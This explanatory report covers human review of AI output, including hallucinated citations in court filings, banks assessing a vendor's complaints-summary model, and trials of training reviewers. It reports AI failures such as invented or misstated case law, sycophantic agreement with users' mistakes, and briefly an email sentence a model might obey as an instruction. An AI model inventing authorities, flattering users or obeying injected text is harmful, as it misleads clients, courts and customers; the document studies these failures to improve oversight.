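A lawyer can remove an invented citation without removing the false claim it supported. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted reworking the brief with AI and not checking the citations. The lawyer then filed a new version without the quotation marks, but it still described the cases inaccurately.

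Such errors may be becoming more common. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. Checking only that each case exists would miss both.

Citation-checking software has the same weakness. Williams describes a test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) in which AI systems looked for planted citation errors in legal briefs. The systems reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misrepresented cases. The system that found the most errors caught 83%, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones, so a lawyer would still have to check many flags by hand.

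### Why the number of cases is not a catch rate

Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out errors that reviewers removed before filing or that nobody noticed.

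Let N be the number of draft filings that contain hallucinated material, d the share that reviewers catch before filing, and s the share of the remaining filings that end up in the database. Then

number of cases = N × (1 − d) × s.

The share of faulty drafts that lawyers catch can't be calculated from the database, because only the number of cases is known. The legal data company Vaquill counted 587 American cases involving lawyers when it analyzed the database on October 12, 2026. If one in ten faulty filings ends up in the database, lawyers filed 5,870 of them. In that case, they would have caught about 41% of their faulty drafts if they had started with 10,000, and about 94% if they had started with 100,000.

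Dividing the known cases by all court cases doesn't show how well review works. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 American cases in the database with roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, or about one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that the true number of hallucinations is almost certainly higher. The 40 million also include cases in which nobody used AI. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which a detector flagged about 1% as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. Counting only AI-assisted filings would give a more useful rate of errors that reach court, but not the number that reviewers caught.

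Many of the cases had no qualified reviewer. Vaquill counted 885 American cases involving people who represented themselves, more than the number involving lawyers. Some cases are also mislabeled. A Stanford CIS researcher selected 117 American cases involving lawyers or other legal staff, then found that two involved people representing themselves and one was a duplicate. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes both suspected and confirmed cases in its total of 100.

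Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, but this decline doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are improving. He largely credits better AI models and tools, which would leave reviewers fewer errors to catch. Reviewers may also be catching more, or more errors may be escaping notice because they are subtler. Recent figures could still rise as he finds more decisions.

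Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Given how much litigation there is, the count suggests that courts rarely deal with hallucinations, but it can't show whether that is because reviewers catch nearly all of them. A firm could learn more about its own lawyers by keeping the AI drafts and recording which invented citations they removed, which remained at filing, and which it discovered only later.

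### Procedure and evidence

Williams's study of New York's court rules also covers related policies, bar association reports and training materials. To follow the rules, lawyers need to know how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them. The legal bodies that issued these documents ask for error rates, independent tests and lists of tasks for which lawyers should not use AI. Williams argues that because no such evidence exists, these bodies rely instead on procedures such as written policies, small trials, mandatory training and human review.

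Court administrators' approval of a tool means that it is safe to use, not that it suits a particular legal task. Some studies have measured error rates, but each covers a few tools and one set of questions. Williams cites one in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. A lawyer can't tell from that study how often a newer tool would misstate a case in a brief.

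Lawyers do have good evidence for one older use of software, sorting documents by their relevance to a lawsuit. A court can accept a measured error rate for this task because the set of documents is fixed and people can check a sample at reasonable cost. A brief is harder to evaluate because checking its reasoning can take as long as writing it, lawyers may disagree about the right answer, and a single invented case is unacceptable however low the average error rate.

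One of Williams's examples is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification. Williams argues that the policy didn't specify how much verification the tool and task required. But catching invented cases only requires looking up every citation. Sullivan & Cromwell's manual required this, and its lawyers still filed the errors. Better data on error rates might not have helped in either case, because people did not carry out an obvious check properly.

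Williams's argument is more convincing for errors that take a long time to find. A lawyer who can't read every cited case in full has to choose what to check, and it would help to know, for example, that a tool rarely invents cases but often overstates their conclusions. Without that knowledge, a signature certifies that a review took place, but nobody can tell from it how many errors the review was likely to miss.

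### What a signature can do

One could defend the rules by saying that a signature is meant to give the signer a reason to be careful and the court someone to hold responsible, rather than to measure anything. Williams also describes certification as a way to assign responsibility, not as proof that the lawyer was right to rely on the AI.

A penalty deters carelessness more when it is larger and more likely. Vaquill found a dollar amount above $1 in 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, and the median amount was $3,000. Suppose checking a brief takes $600 worth of a lawyer's time. A lawyer who cared only about a $3,000 penalty would check the brief only if the chance of being penalized for not checking were above 20%. If the lawyer would also lose $57,000 in future work, the threshold would fall to 1%. Public embarrassment and suspension may therefore deter lawyers more than the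 typical fine.

It's hard to tell how well this works. Vaquill counted 14 American cases involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 12, so the penalty in *Mata* did not end them. But lawyers' use of AI also grew, and there might have been many more cases without the threat of penalties. Researchers could compare New York judges who adopt the model rule with those who don't, though the difference might be small because all signers already have duties under the older rules.

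Sterz and colleagues suggest that accountability may make reviewers more attentive, but it may also cause stress or discourage them from rejecting output if they have to justify each rejection. The New York model rule mostly avoids this last problem because it requires lawyers to vouch for what they file but not to explain what they removed.

Assigning responsibility is also useful after an error gets past review. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty and said it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. The possibility of leniency gives lawyers a reason to correct errors promptly, whether or not the threat of a penalty made them more careful when checking the work.

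### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system may take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She argues that just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb blame and protect the reputation of the technology and the organization behind it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* raises the same concern about oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so.

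Sterz and colleagues consider a person morally responsible only if the person has epistemic access, causal power and self-control. These conditions help identify when such blame is unfair, though Sterz and colleagues caution against treating them as a legal definition. A lawyer who had time to look up a case and didn't can fairly be blamed. A junior lawyer who has an hour to check a long AI-written brief, and no authority to delay the filing, is much less responsible for missing an omission that would have taken a day to find.

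Making the signer responsible can also protect people with even less power, such as interns. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who discovered a problem with AI-generated citations before a hearing, did not tell the court, and falsely blamed a legal intern. The lawyer was suspended for a year and a day, with all but 90 days stayed on probation.

But others besides the signer could often have prevented the error. Managers decide how much time reviewers get, and vendors decide how a tool presents its answers. In *Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a product sold to lawyers. The court warned that errors remain a risk even with tools from trusted legal technology companies, and the lawyer who signs is responsible whichever tool they use. Opinion 512 makes managers partly responsible by requiring them to set clear policies on AI, and Article 26 of the EU Act will require organizations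 to support their overseers.

People who represent themselves have no firm to share the responsibility. Where a New York judge adopts the model rule, they have to certify the same review as a lawyer, often without legal training or a research subscription. They can look up a case name in a free database, and Hicks (2026) describes free tools in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. But Hicks also warns of AI-written arguments that hurt the client in ways that are easy to miss. Someone without legal training could confirm that every cited case is real and still file such an argument.

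## Why risk and compliance staff find generative AI hard to assess

People who sign AI-assisted documents seldom know how often the AI system makes mistakes. In a bank, the risk and compliance staff who check the business units, known as the second line, are responsible for finding out. Their existing methods for assessing models that predict loan defaults or market losses rely on features that text generators lack.

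### Effective challenge and a credit score

Bank regulators call the standard for such an assessment effective challenge. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) defines it as "critical analysis conducted by objective experts" who evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes at every stage of its life. The experts need enough knowledge to criticize the model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get it changed. An expert with no say over the model's use can't provide effective challenge, nor can an executive who has the power to stop the model but doesn't know what to ask about it.

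A conventional credit-scoring model, for example, might use a dozen inputs, such as income, existing debt and missed payments, to estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year. Its documentation lists those inputs and identifies the past loans the developers used to build the model. An assessor can ask whether those loans include any from a recession, or whether an input such as postcode might stand in for ethnicity. The output is a single number, which is always the same for the same application.

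The assessor can also find out which inputs mattered. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, surveyed 118 firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of those using AI, 81% had some method for explaining its output. The most popular methods estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, so an assessor might learn that a low score came mostly from missed payments.

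Then comes the back-test, which compares old predictions with what happened. Suppose the bank made 10,000 loans and a year has passed.

| Predicted probability of default | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 40 | 43 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 90 | 96 |
| 8% | 2,000 | 160 | 171 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 262 |

If defaults are independent, the standard deviation of the number of defaults among n loans that each have probability p of default is √(np(1 − p)). For the riskiest loans this is √(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 12.6, so the 62 extra defaults are nearly five standard deviations above the expected number. The other three groups are all within one standard deviation of their expected numbers. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, but a recession that hit many borrowers at once might explain it. The assessor can now ask the developers about a specific problem.

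The back-test is limited because the bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. But a compliance officer with little idea of how the model works could still see from this table where it went wrong.

### The same steps applied to a complaints assistant

Now suppose the bank buys an assistant that uses a vendor's language model to summarize complaints for the employees who handle them. A customer writes a long email about a £35 overdraft fee, which she blames on a wrong balance in the bank's app. Near the end she mentions that she has just left hospital and hasn't been opening her post. According to the summary, she disputes the fee, blames the app and wants a refund. This is true, but a handler who reads only the summary won't know that she may need extra help.

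| Step | Credit-scoring model | Complaints assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Check the inputs | A documented list of variables | Anything a customer might write, plus the bank's prompt |
| Check the output | One number | Free text, with many acceptable versions |
| Find the outcome | The borrower repaid or defaulted | No later event reveals what the summary should have included |
| Back-test | Compare expected and actual defaults | People read complaints and summaries side by side |
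| Monitor | The model stays the same until the bank changes it | The vendor may change the model |
| Examine the development data | The bank has the past loans | The vendor may not disclose the training text |

Inputs are hard to assess because customers can describe the same hardship in very different ways. One writes that she is vulnerable and another that things have been difficult since the operation, and the assistant might include only the more explicit statement. The bank's prompt also affects the summary, and a request for "what the customer wants" could easily produce one that omits the hospital stay. Even at a temperature of 0, a change of wording can change the summary. In Fox and colleagues' audit of AI scribes, a stricter instruction greatly reduced the number of errors that an AI judge upheld. A minor rewording would probably matter less, but an assessor can't know how much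 less without testing it.

To measure the outcome, the bank could check whether customers accept its decisions or take their complaints to an ombudsman. But what customers do depends on the decision, the handler and their own patience as well as the summary. The woman with the overdraft fee may give up, and the bank would then record her complaint as resolved.

So people have to do the comparison, and this takes a lot of reading. To estimate a fault rate of around 5% to within 2 percentage points, they need about

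1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456

summaries. At ten minutes each, that is 76 hours of work, whereas loan defaults turn up in the bank's own records. The readers may also disagree about what belongs in a summary, as the two clinicians did when they reviewed possible omissions from summaries of hospital stays.

The bank may have to repeat the work whenever the vendor changes the model, because the old results describe a system the bank no longer uses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the fault rate from 5% to 8%, the bank would need separate samples of roughly 1,050 summaries from each version, or about 175 hours of reading per version.

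Undisclosed training data can undermine even a careful test. If the bank tests the assistant on complaints that an ombudsman has published, those complaints may have been in the model's training data, and the model may do better on them than on new ones. The assessor also can't check whether the training data included many examples of people mentioning illness only indirectly.

### Three different shortages

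A compliance officer who says an AI assistant is impossible to assess may lack technical knowledge, information from the vendor, or an accepted test. Each of these makes the officer cautious and delays the decision, so people can easily blame the officer's lack of training when the cause is one of the other two.

If the bank replaced the officer with an engineer who builds language models, the engineer would know what temperature does, why a model may drop a detail from a long email and what is missing from a vendor's test report. Training the officer could have closed many of these gaps in knowledge. But even the engineer wouldn't know what text the vendor used to train the model or when the vendor last changed it. Training could help the officer decide what to ask for, but the bank needs a contract that obliges the vendor to answer, and it may lack the bargaining power to get one.

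Even if the vendor discloses everything, the engineer still has no generally accepted definition of a faulty complaint summary, no standard set of complaints to test the assistant on, and no agreed error rate above which a bank should reject it. Two competent assessors could look at the same evidence and reach opposite decisions. Firms, regulators and researchers would have to develop a common test before anyone could teach it.

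The distinction affects what a bank should spend money on. Training officers won't get the vendor to promise notice of model changes, and officers who can't understand the vendor's documents won't benefit from full access to them.

### What supervisors and surveys have found

Firms report all three shortages. The Bank of England (2026) held three roundtables in late 2025 with smaller and UK-focused banks, global banks and insurers. Participants said that second-line staff remained cautious about AI and that this could delay its use, but they disagreed about whether the caution was excessive. Possible reasons for it included a lack of AI skills and a wish to prove that the firm had met its supervisors' expectations.

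Participants also said contract negotiations were slow because AI vendors varied in how well they knew the rules financial firms must follow. Several suggested that the Bank bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for vendors, and some wanted industry experts to define and share best practice. Neither proposal is about training compliance staff. The roundtables were about obstacles to adopting AI, though. The Bank gave no numbers and did not say how many participants worked in the second line.

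In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the FCA, only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on assurances from the vendor. These percentages come from *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) relays a Financial Times report. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded to the survey and 105 completed the full version. If the 24% and 81% are shares of the same firms, at least 5% claimed a deep understanding and still relied mainly on the vendor's assurances.

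This matters more as banks buy more of their important systems. DIGIT reports that third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. In the 2024 survey, risk and compliance departments were among the heaviest users of outside products, which made up 64% of their AI uses.

The 24% does not show a decline from 2024, when 34% of firms reported a "complete understanding" of their AI and 46% a "partial understanding". The 2024 survey had a different group of respondents and covered AI that firms had built in-house as well as AI they had bought.

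In the older survey, the Bank of England attributed firms' partial understanding largely to third-party models, which firms said they understood less completely than their own. If staff understand the models their firm builds but not the ones it buys, they more likely lack information than ability, although the bought models may also be more complex. In the 2026 survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a constraint on using outside AI, which points more directly to missing information.

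*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covers many more countries. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Centre surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. Of the regulators, 79% rated explainability as critical or important to their objectives, but only half of the firms had adopted methods for explaining AI output. The vendors thought that more than half of their clients had little or no expertise in using these methods. This is the most direct figure on skills, but it is the opinion of companies that may sell help with the problem, so it is at most a reason to investigate further.

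Even expert staff would have trouble assessing AI if their firm couldn't measure its results. In the same survey, 55% of firms found it difficult to measure the value of their AI, as did 76% of large financial institutions. A bank that can't tell whether its complaints assistant saves money may also not know how often the assistant leaves out a customer's illness. About two-thirds of firms did not monitor their AI for bias.

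These surveys relied on firms' descriptions of themselves and did not test anyone's knowledge. Participation in the Cambridge survey was voluntary, and 37% of the firms in it had no more than about 50 employees, so many of them may not have had a separate second line. The evidence supports the claim that firms have limited insight into the AI they buy, but it doesn't show how much easier that AI would be to assess if compliance officers knew more.

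### What SR 26-2 asks of American banks

American banks have detailed guidance for assessing credit-scoring models but almost none for generative AI tools such as complaints assistants. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued SR 26-2 to replace guidance from 2011. A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving".

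Even without the footnote, the guidance would not have covered complaint summaries, because it defines a model as something that turns data into "quantitative estimates". The footnote also excludes a language model that rates each complaint's severity from 1 to 5. An older kind of AI that sorts complaints by topic is still covered. A bank could therefore use both kinds of AI in the same complaints department and have guidance only for the one that is easier to assess.

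The Federal Reserve's guidance leaves banks to choose suitable controls for anything outside its scope, using their own risk management and governance practices. Sullivan & Cromwell interpret this to mean that generative AI is still subject to the general expectations for banks. A bank therefore has to decide for itself who approves an AI assistant, which tests it must pass, how often to repeat them and who can switch it off.

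The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for failing to follow it, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

A bank could choose to apply the parts of the guidance that suit the assistant. The guidance says a bank may need to use a model before validating it, and suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. For the assistant, the bank could start with complaints about small fees and have handlers read the full text of each one. The advice on vendors is harder to apply, because it recommends that banks learn about a model's design, development data and performance while acknowledging that vendors may withhold code, data or methods.

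There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, since the previous guidance lasted fifteen years and detailed tests written for the language models of early 2026 might have been out of date within one. But leaving such tests out does nothing to create an accepted one. An opinion piece in American Banker complains that bankers must now resolve many of their concerns about AI themselves. The regulators said they would ask for public comment on how banks use AI, including generative AI, but as of July 9, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this as planned.

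British regulators have relied on general principles and examples. Most participants at the Bank of England's roundtables saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. But LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a republished article by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that firms have struggled to see how the existing rules apply to new uses. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices. It warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). That warning fits the finding that 81% of firms depend mainly on vendors' assurances, but a bank that wants to depend on them less needs another way to judge the system.

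### Testing results without understanding the internals

Compliance staff may not need to know how a language model works if they can say what it should achieve and test whether it does. Several participants at the Bank of England's roundtables argued similarly that the traditional emphasis on how a model turns inputs into outputs was no longer tenable or fully effective for complex AI. They wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

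Banks already assess people without examining how their minds work. A compliance officer who wants to know whether complaint handlers treat customers fairly reads a sample of their files. In Britain, the FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, so compliance staff have to define good outcomes anyway. Even the American guidance states that, for some models, studying the theory may be less practical than comparing the model with others.

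For the complaints assistant, the officer could write four requirements:

- The summary states what went wrong and what the customer wants.
- It contains nothing that the complaint doesn't support.
- It includes every sign that the customer may be vulnerable, such as illness or bereavement.
- It keeps the same facts when someone rewrites the complaint in different words.

Writing these requirements takes knowledge of complaints, not of language models, so the officer may do it better than an engineer. To test the third requirement, two experienced handlers could mark the signs of vulnerability in 300 past complaints before anyone sees the summaries. Suppose the assistant leaves out a sign in 12 of them, or 4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 7%. If the bank receives 5,000 such complaints a year, the assistant would miss signs of vulnerability for about 100 to 350 customers.

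The officer can then compare this with the summaries that handlers used to write themselves. If those left out signs of vulnerability in 10% of cases, the assistant is an improvement, though still far from perfect. This comparison matters because documents that people write are often incomplete, like the handwritten discharge notes in Seoul.

Specific requirements also reduce several of the earlier problems. The bank doesn't need a single correct summary, because any version that mentions the hospital stay passes. Rewriting 50 complaints in four ways each would show how much the customer's wording matters. The bank's own unpublished complaints are unlikely to have been in the training data. When the vendor changes the model, the bank can rerun the same 300 complaints. Because the handlers have already marked what to look for, checking might take one minute per summary instead of ten, for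 a total of five hours. However, a set this small would reliably reveal only a large deterioration, such as a rise in the failure rate from 4% to 10%, and the bank still has to know when the model has changed or run the test on a schedule.

Rare faults are a bigger weakness. If the assistant invents a threat of legal action in one complaint out of every 1,000, the chance of seeing this at least once in 300 summaries is

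1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

The test also covers only the faults somebody thought to include. A customer's email could contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction, such as a request to describe the complaint as urgent. An officer who has never heard of this problem won't test for it. Knowing how language models tend to fail is therefore still useful, even if knowing the mathematics inside them is not. A course could plausibly teach staff about these failures.

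Testing could get easier in one respect if the bank let the assistant take actions such as issuing refunds. A refund is correct if the right customer gets the right amount, and the bank's accounts record the payment, so checking it is a little more like back-testing a credit score. But a wrong refund takes effect before anyone reviews it. No more than 9% of the British firms that completed the full 2026 survey had or planned agents for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

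For the complaints assistant, the argument against studying the internals is mostly right, but it depends on the bank running its own tests, and many firms don't seem to. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had a firmwide AI policy, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half periodic reviews. A vendor's test results are a poor substitute, because the vendor hasn't seen this bank's complaints and may have a different idea of what a summary should include.

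The officer also needs the authority to act on the result. The bank probably can't retrain the vendor's model, but it can change the prompt, require handlers to read the full text of any complaint that mentions health, or stop using the assistant. If the officer finds that 4% of summaries leave out a sign of vulnerability but can't insist on any of these measures, there is no effective challenge, even though the test was sound.

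## Training reviewers

Some courses on AI explain how a language model generates each word, while others have people look for mistakes in sample drafts. These lessons could affect the share of errors a reviewer catches differently, so evidence about one kind of course may not apply to another.

### Four things a course can teach

Suppose a hospital wants to train the doctors who check its AI-written discharge letters.

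| Content | Example | How it could raise the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| How models work | A model produces likely words, so it can write a plausible dose that isn't in the chart | Doctors trust fluent text less and check for longer |
| How models typically fail | The hospital's system often lists medicines that the patient has stopped taking | Doctors look first where errors are most likely |
| How to check this kind of output | Compare each dose with the chart, and note what the letter must contain before reading it | Doctors can find errors they had no reason to suspect |
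| Practice with feedback | Check 20 letters, some with seeded errors, then see which errors escaped | Doctors learn how many errors they miss and what those errors look like |

Lijo's model of checking, in which κ is the average time it takes to find an error, can be used to compare extra time with better technique. A doctor who spends 3 minutes on a letter, with κ at 5 minutes, catches 45% of errors. If the doctor spends a fourth minute because of a lesson on how models work, the catch rate rises to 55%. If a lesson on checking cuts κ to 3 minutes instead, the doctor catches 63% in the same time as before. The doctor is also likely to skip the fourth minute on a busy day, and general wariness may produce more false alarms.

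Lessons on typical failures are more specific, but they mainly help reviewers catch the failures they cover. If a failure pattern accounts for a share k of all errors, and a lesson raises the catch rate for those errors from d to d′, the overall catch rate rises by k(d′ − d). Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, call k the pattern's coverage. They considered a pattern worth teaching if the model got at least a third of the matching questions wrong.

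On 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. If reviewers caught 30% of all errors, and a lesson raised that to 90% for the errors it covered, the overall catch rate would rise to about 53% for GPT-3.5 Turbo but 37% for GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and grouping the problems differently might reveal more patterns. Still, an organization that teaches failure patterns may have to rewrite its lessons whenever the vendor changes the model.

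Reviewers may also need help interpreting test results. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a score of 85% on a standard benchmark means little to most users, and proposes simple summaries of how well a model is likely to perform. For the doctors, a summary might state how many of the hospital's last 200 letters had a wrong dose.

### What the rules require

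Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally required organizations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, according to the European Commission's questions and answers, *AI Literacy*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened this duty. Organizations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee "any specific level" of it in any individual.

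The measures still have to suit the staff's knowledge and experience, the setting, and the people on whom the organization uses the AI. Article 4 applies beyond high-risk systems, unlike the Act's oversight rules, so it also covers a European law firm whose lawyers draft briefs with a chatbot.

The new wording took effect in late July 2026, three days after publication, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Regulators had been due to start enforcing the original duty about a week later, based on the date in Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As*. EU lawmakers said a strict duty did not suit every organization and added to the burden on smaller companies. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

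Article 4 sets no minimum hours and requires no test. An employer could plausibly comply by giving reviewers a short course on how models work, even if they caught no more errors afterward.

New York's courts are stricter about who must attend. The policy in *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (New York State Unified Court System, 2025) requires all judges, and all other employees with computer access, to take an initial course and continuing training. Nobody may use generative AI for court work, on any device, before finishing the initial course. The policy itself explains why models invent citations and tells staff to compare an AI summary with the original before colleagues rely on it. But it doesn't specify how long the course should last or whether staff have to pass a test.

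A training requirement also can't stop people who ignore it. The Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) describes a federal judge in New Jersey who blamed made-up case law on an intern's unauthorized use of ChatGPT. State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced the bill in November 2026. It would make it misconduct for a New York judge to issue an order that cites nonexistent law, which would penalize errors that escape review even if the judge had taken the course.

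### A certificate for risk staff

The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP), which certifies financial risk managers, introduced a Risk and AI certificate in 2024. Its readings cover the methods behind AI, risks such as bias and opacity, ethics, and the governance of data and models. Candidates need roughly 100 hours or more of preparation for a four-hour exam with 80 multiple-choice questions.

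This content suits second-line staff, who have to question vendors and developers about a system. But a multiple-choice exam tests whether candidates know that public test data can end up in a model's training data, not whether they would notice the problem in a vendor's report.

A bank could test this with a version of seeded errors, planting three flaws in a realistic test report for a complaints assistant and giving the report to compliance officers. The flaws might be test complaints copied from an ombudsman's website, a sample too small to support the claimed error rate, and results from an older version of the model. The officers would list their objections and then see which flaws they had missed.

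### Trials with trained physicians

In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points even though all of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI, so the course was not sufficient protection. But the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have lost just as many points or far more. Their later trial of a traffic-light warning has the same limitation, because all 72 physicians had training in AI.

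A separate trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested whether physicians trained to use a language model benefit from using one. The researchers trained 60 physicians, then randomly assigned them to diagnose up to six written cases with or without a model. Both groups could use conventional resources. The results below are for the 58 who finished.

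| | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average diagnostic reasoning score | 71.4% | 42.6% |
| Average time per case | 604 seconds | 635 seconds |

The adjusted difference in scores was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). The difference in time could easily be due to chance. Both groups had AI education, so the 27.5 points measure the benefit of having the model, although the paper concludes that the education is critical.

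The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. But physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Pakistani university where the lead researcher works. He said the model seemed to miss warning signs and contextual factors in these cases. The course included lessons on recognizing when AI is wrong, but the physicians may have noticed these details because of their medical training.

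In an American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians who had not taken a comparable course. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with a model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that benefits may be larger when physicians also receive AI literacy training.

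Training could explain some of the difference between gains of 2 and 27.5 points, but so could the physicians' starting points. The Pakistani physicians scored 43% without the model, so they had much more room to improve. In the American trial, the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it and about 14 points higher than physicians who used it. The trained Pakistani physicians scored 11.5 points below their model, which is only slightly closer. The trials used different physicians and versions of the model, so even this small difference may not be due to training.

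### An exercise for medical students

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. Students who had done poorly before using the chatbot benefited most.

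The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those who got worse and those who got better both reported more influence than those whose accuracy stayed the same. They evidently knew the AI had changed their minds but didn't seem able to tell whether the change was for the better.

Every student attended the lecture, so its effect is unknown. The study also had no group that ranked the diagnoses twice without AI, so some students with low first scores might have improved just by thinking about the case again.

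The exercise could still be useful for teaching because, unlike a lecture, it lets a teacher show each of the 26 students the moment they abandoned a better answer. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining lessons on AI's limitations with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion.

### Comparisons that come closer

To test whether training raises the catch rate, researchers would have to give trained and untrained reviewers the same drafts with seeded errors. No published trial seems to have done this with AI-written medical, legal or financial documents. Some studies come closer to this design than the trials with physicians do.

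*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared middle-school students who attended a short AI literacy workshop with students who did not, as they used a language model to solve science problems. The trained students accepted fewer vague prompts and asked more follow-up questions. They also gave more weight to whether the prompt had been specific enough when they judged the model's answers. But they were not clearly better at telling vague prompts from specific ones, so some of the change may have been general caution.

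Stringham and colleagues tested whether people can learn to predict when a model will fail. Twenty adults, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, first decided whether they would use GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at predicting its failures, and those without graduate training in computer science improved most.

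The lessons raised participants' accuracy at anticipating failures from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts, but lowered it from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions from the lessons to questions that didn't fit them. Similarly, a reviewer who learns that a system is reliable with medicines could wrongly trust it with allergies.

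The study had no control group, and seeing the questions twice may have helped. An earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues found that similar lessons did not make people more accurate when they answered such questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues suggest that people can recognize when the model is likely to be wrong without knowing the right answer. That would still be useful, because a reviewer who doubts a dose can look it up or ask a colleague.

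Training people to question an AI system can reduce some errors and leave others in place. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their importance for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Participants' own mistakes carried over into the AI's advice and made their final rankings worse. They then received either general training in prompting or training on sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with its user. Afterward, the AI copied participants' wrong rankings less often, but their mistakes still affected its advice. If a reviewer asks a chatbot to confirm a mistaken suspicion, the mistake may affect its answer in the same way.

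### Knowing more and feeling surer

Many courses measure success by asking people how much they know. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model to learn how developers train one, while 133 people in a control group did not. Those who played the model rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 versus 51.4, a moderate difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. These ratings don't show whether either group would have caught more errors.

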